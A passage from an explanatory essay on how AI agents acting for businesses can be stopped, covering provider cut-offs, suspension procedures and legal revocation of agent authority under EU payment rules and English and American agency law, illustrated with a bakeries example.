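Zhang and Xu's argument about platforms probably applies here too. A company that has spent months adapting its agents to one model is in a weak position if the provider changes its terms. It can keep a second provider's model ready, but would then have to test its agents with both models. The second model would also make the first provider's cut-off less effective as an emergency control.

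The reason for the cut-off should determine the procedure. If an agent is attacking someone, the provider should be able to suspend it immediately, but should then explain why and offer a prompt appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. In a commercial dispute there is usually time to give notice first. The provider should suspend one agent instead of the whole account where it can, but this requires the company to include in each request a unique identifier for the agent making it.

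### What legal revocation adds

Legal revocation ends an agent's authority to act for someone, even if services still accept its token. Blycha and colleagues call this a legal kill switch. It can change who bears the loss from a payment, though it can't stop the payment from leaving the account.

Under the EU's second payment services directive, a payer can withdraw consent to a series of payments, and any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised. Suppose the bakeries withdraw consent at 10:10, but the payments service keeps accepting the agent's token until 11:00. If the agent makes a payment at 10:20, the bakeries may be able to get the money back from their payment provider. Business customers can sign away the right to withdraw consent, so whether the bakeries have it depends on their contract.

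For other transactions, the outcome often depends on what the other side knew. In English and American law, ending an agent's authority doesn't always protect the principal, the person the agent acted for. If a supplier reasonably believes that the agent still has authority, a new order may bind the principal. These rules developed for human agents, and how far courts will apply them to software is unsettled. Even so, the bakeries should tell their suppliers and the payments service promptly and keep proof of when they did, because a notice on the company's own console won't help if the suppliers can't see it.

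Legal revocation can also reach parties that the console can't. If the company ignores the bakeries' instruction to stop the agent, the bakeries can sue for breach of contract or seek a court order. A court order may be the only way to make a provider in the same country shut down a sub-agent. Getting one takes hours at best, and it achieves little against an anonymous attacker or a provider abroad that ignores the court.

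Blycha and colleagues point out that identity protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who granted the authority had the right to do so. They propose registering each agent under an identified legal person and attaching legal terms that software checks when the agent acts. Ending the agent's legal authority could then also make participating services refuse its requests. They list participants outside the system as one of the proposal's limits and testing in practice as an open question.
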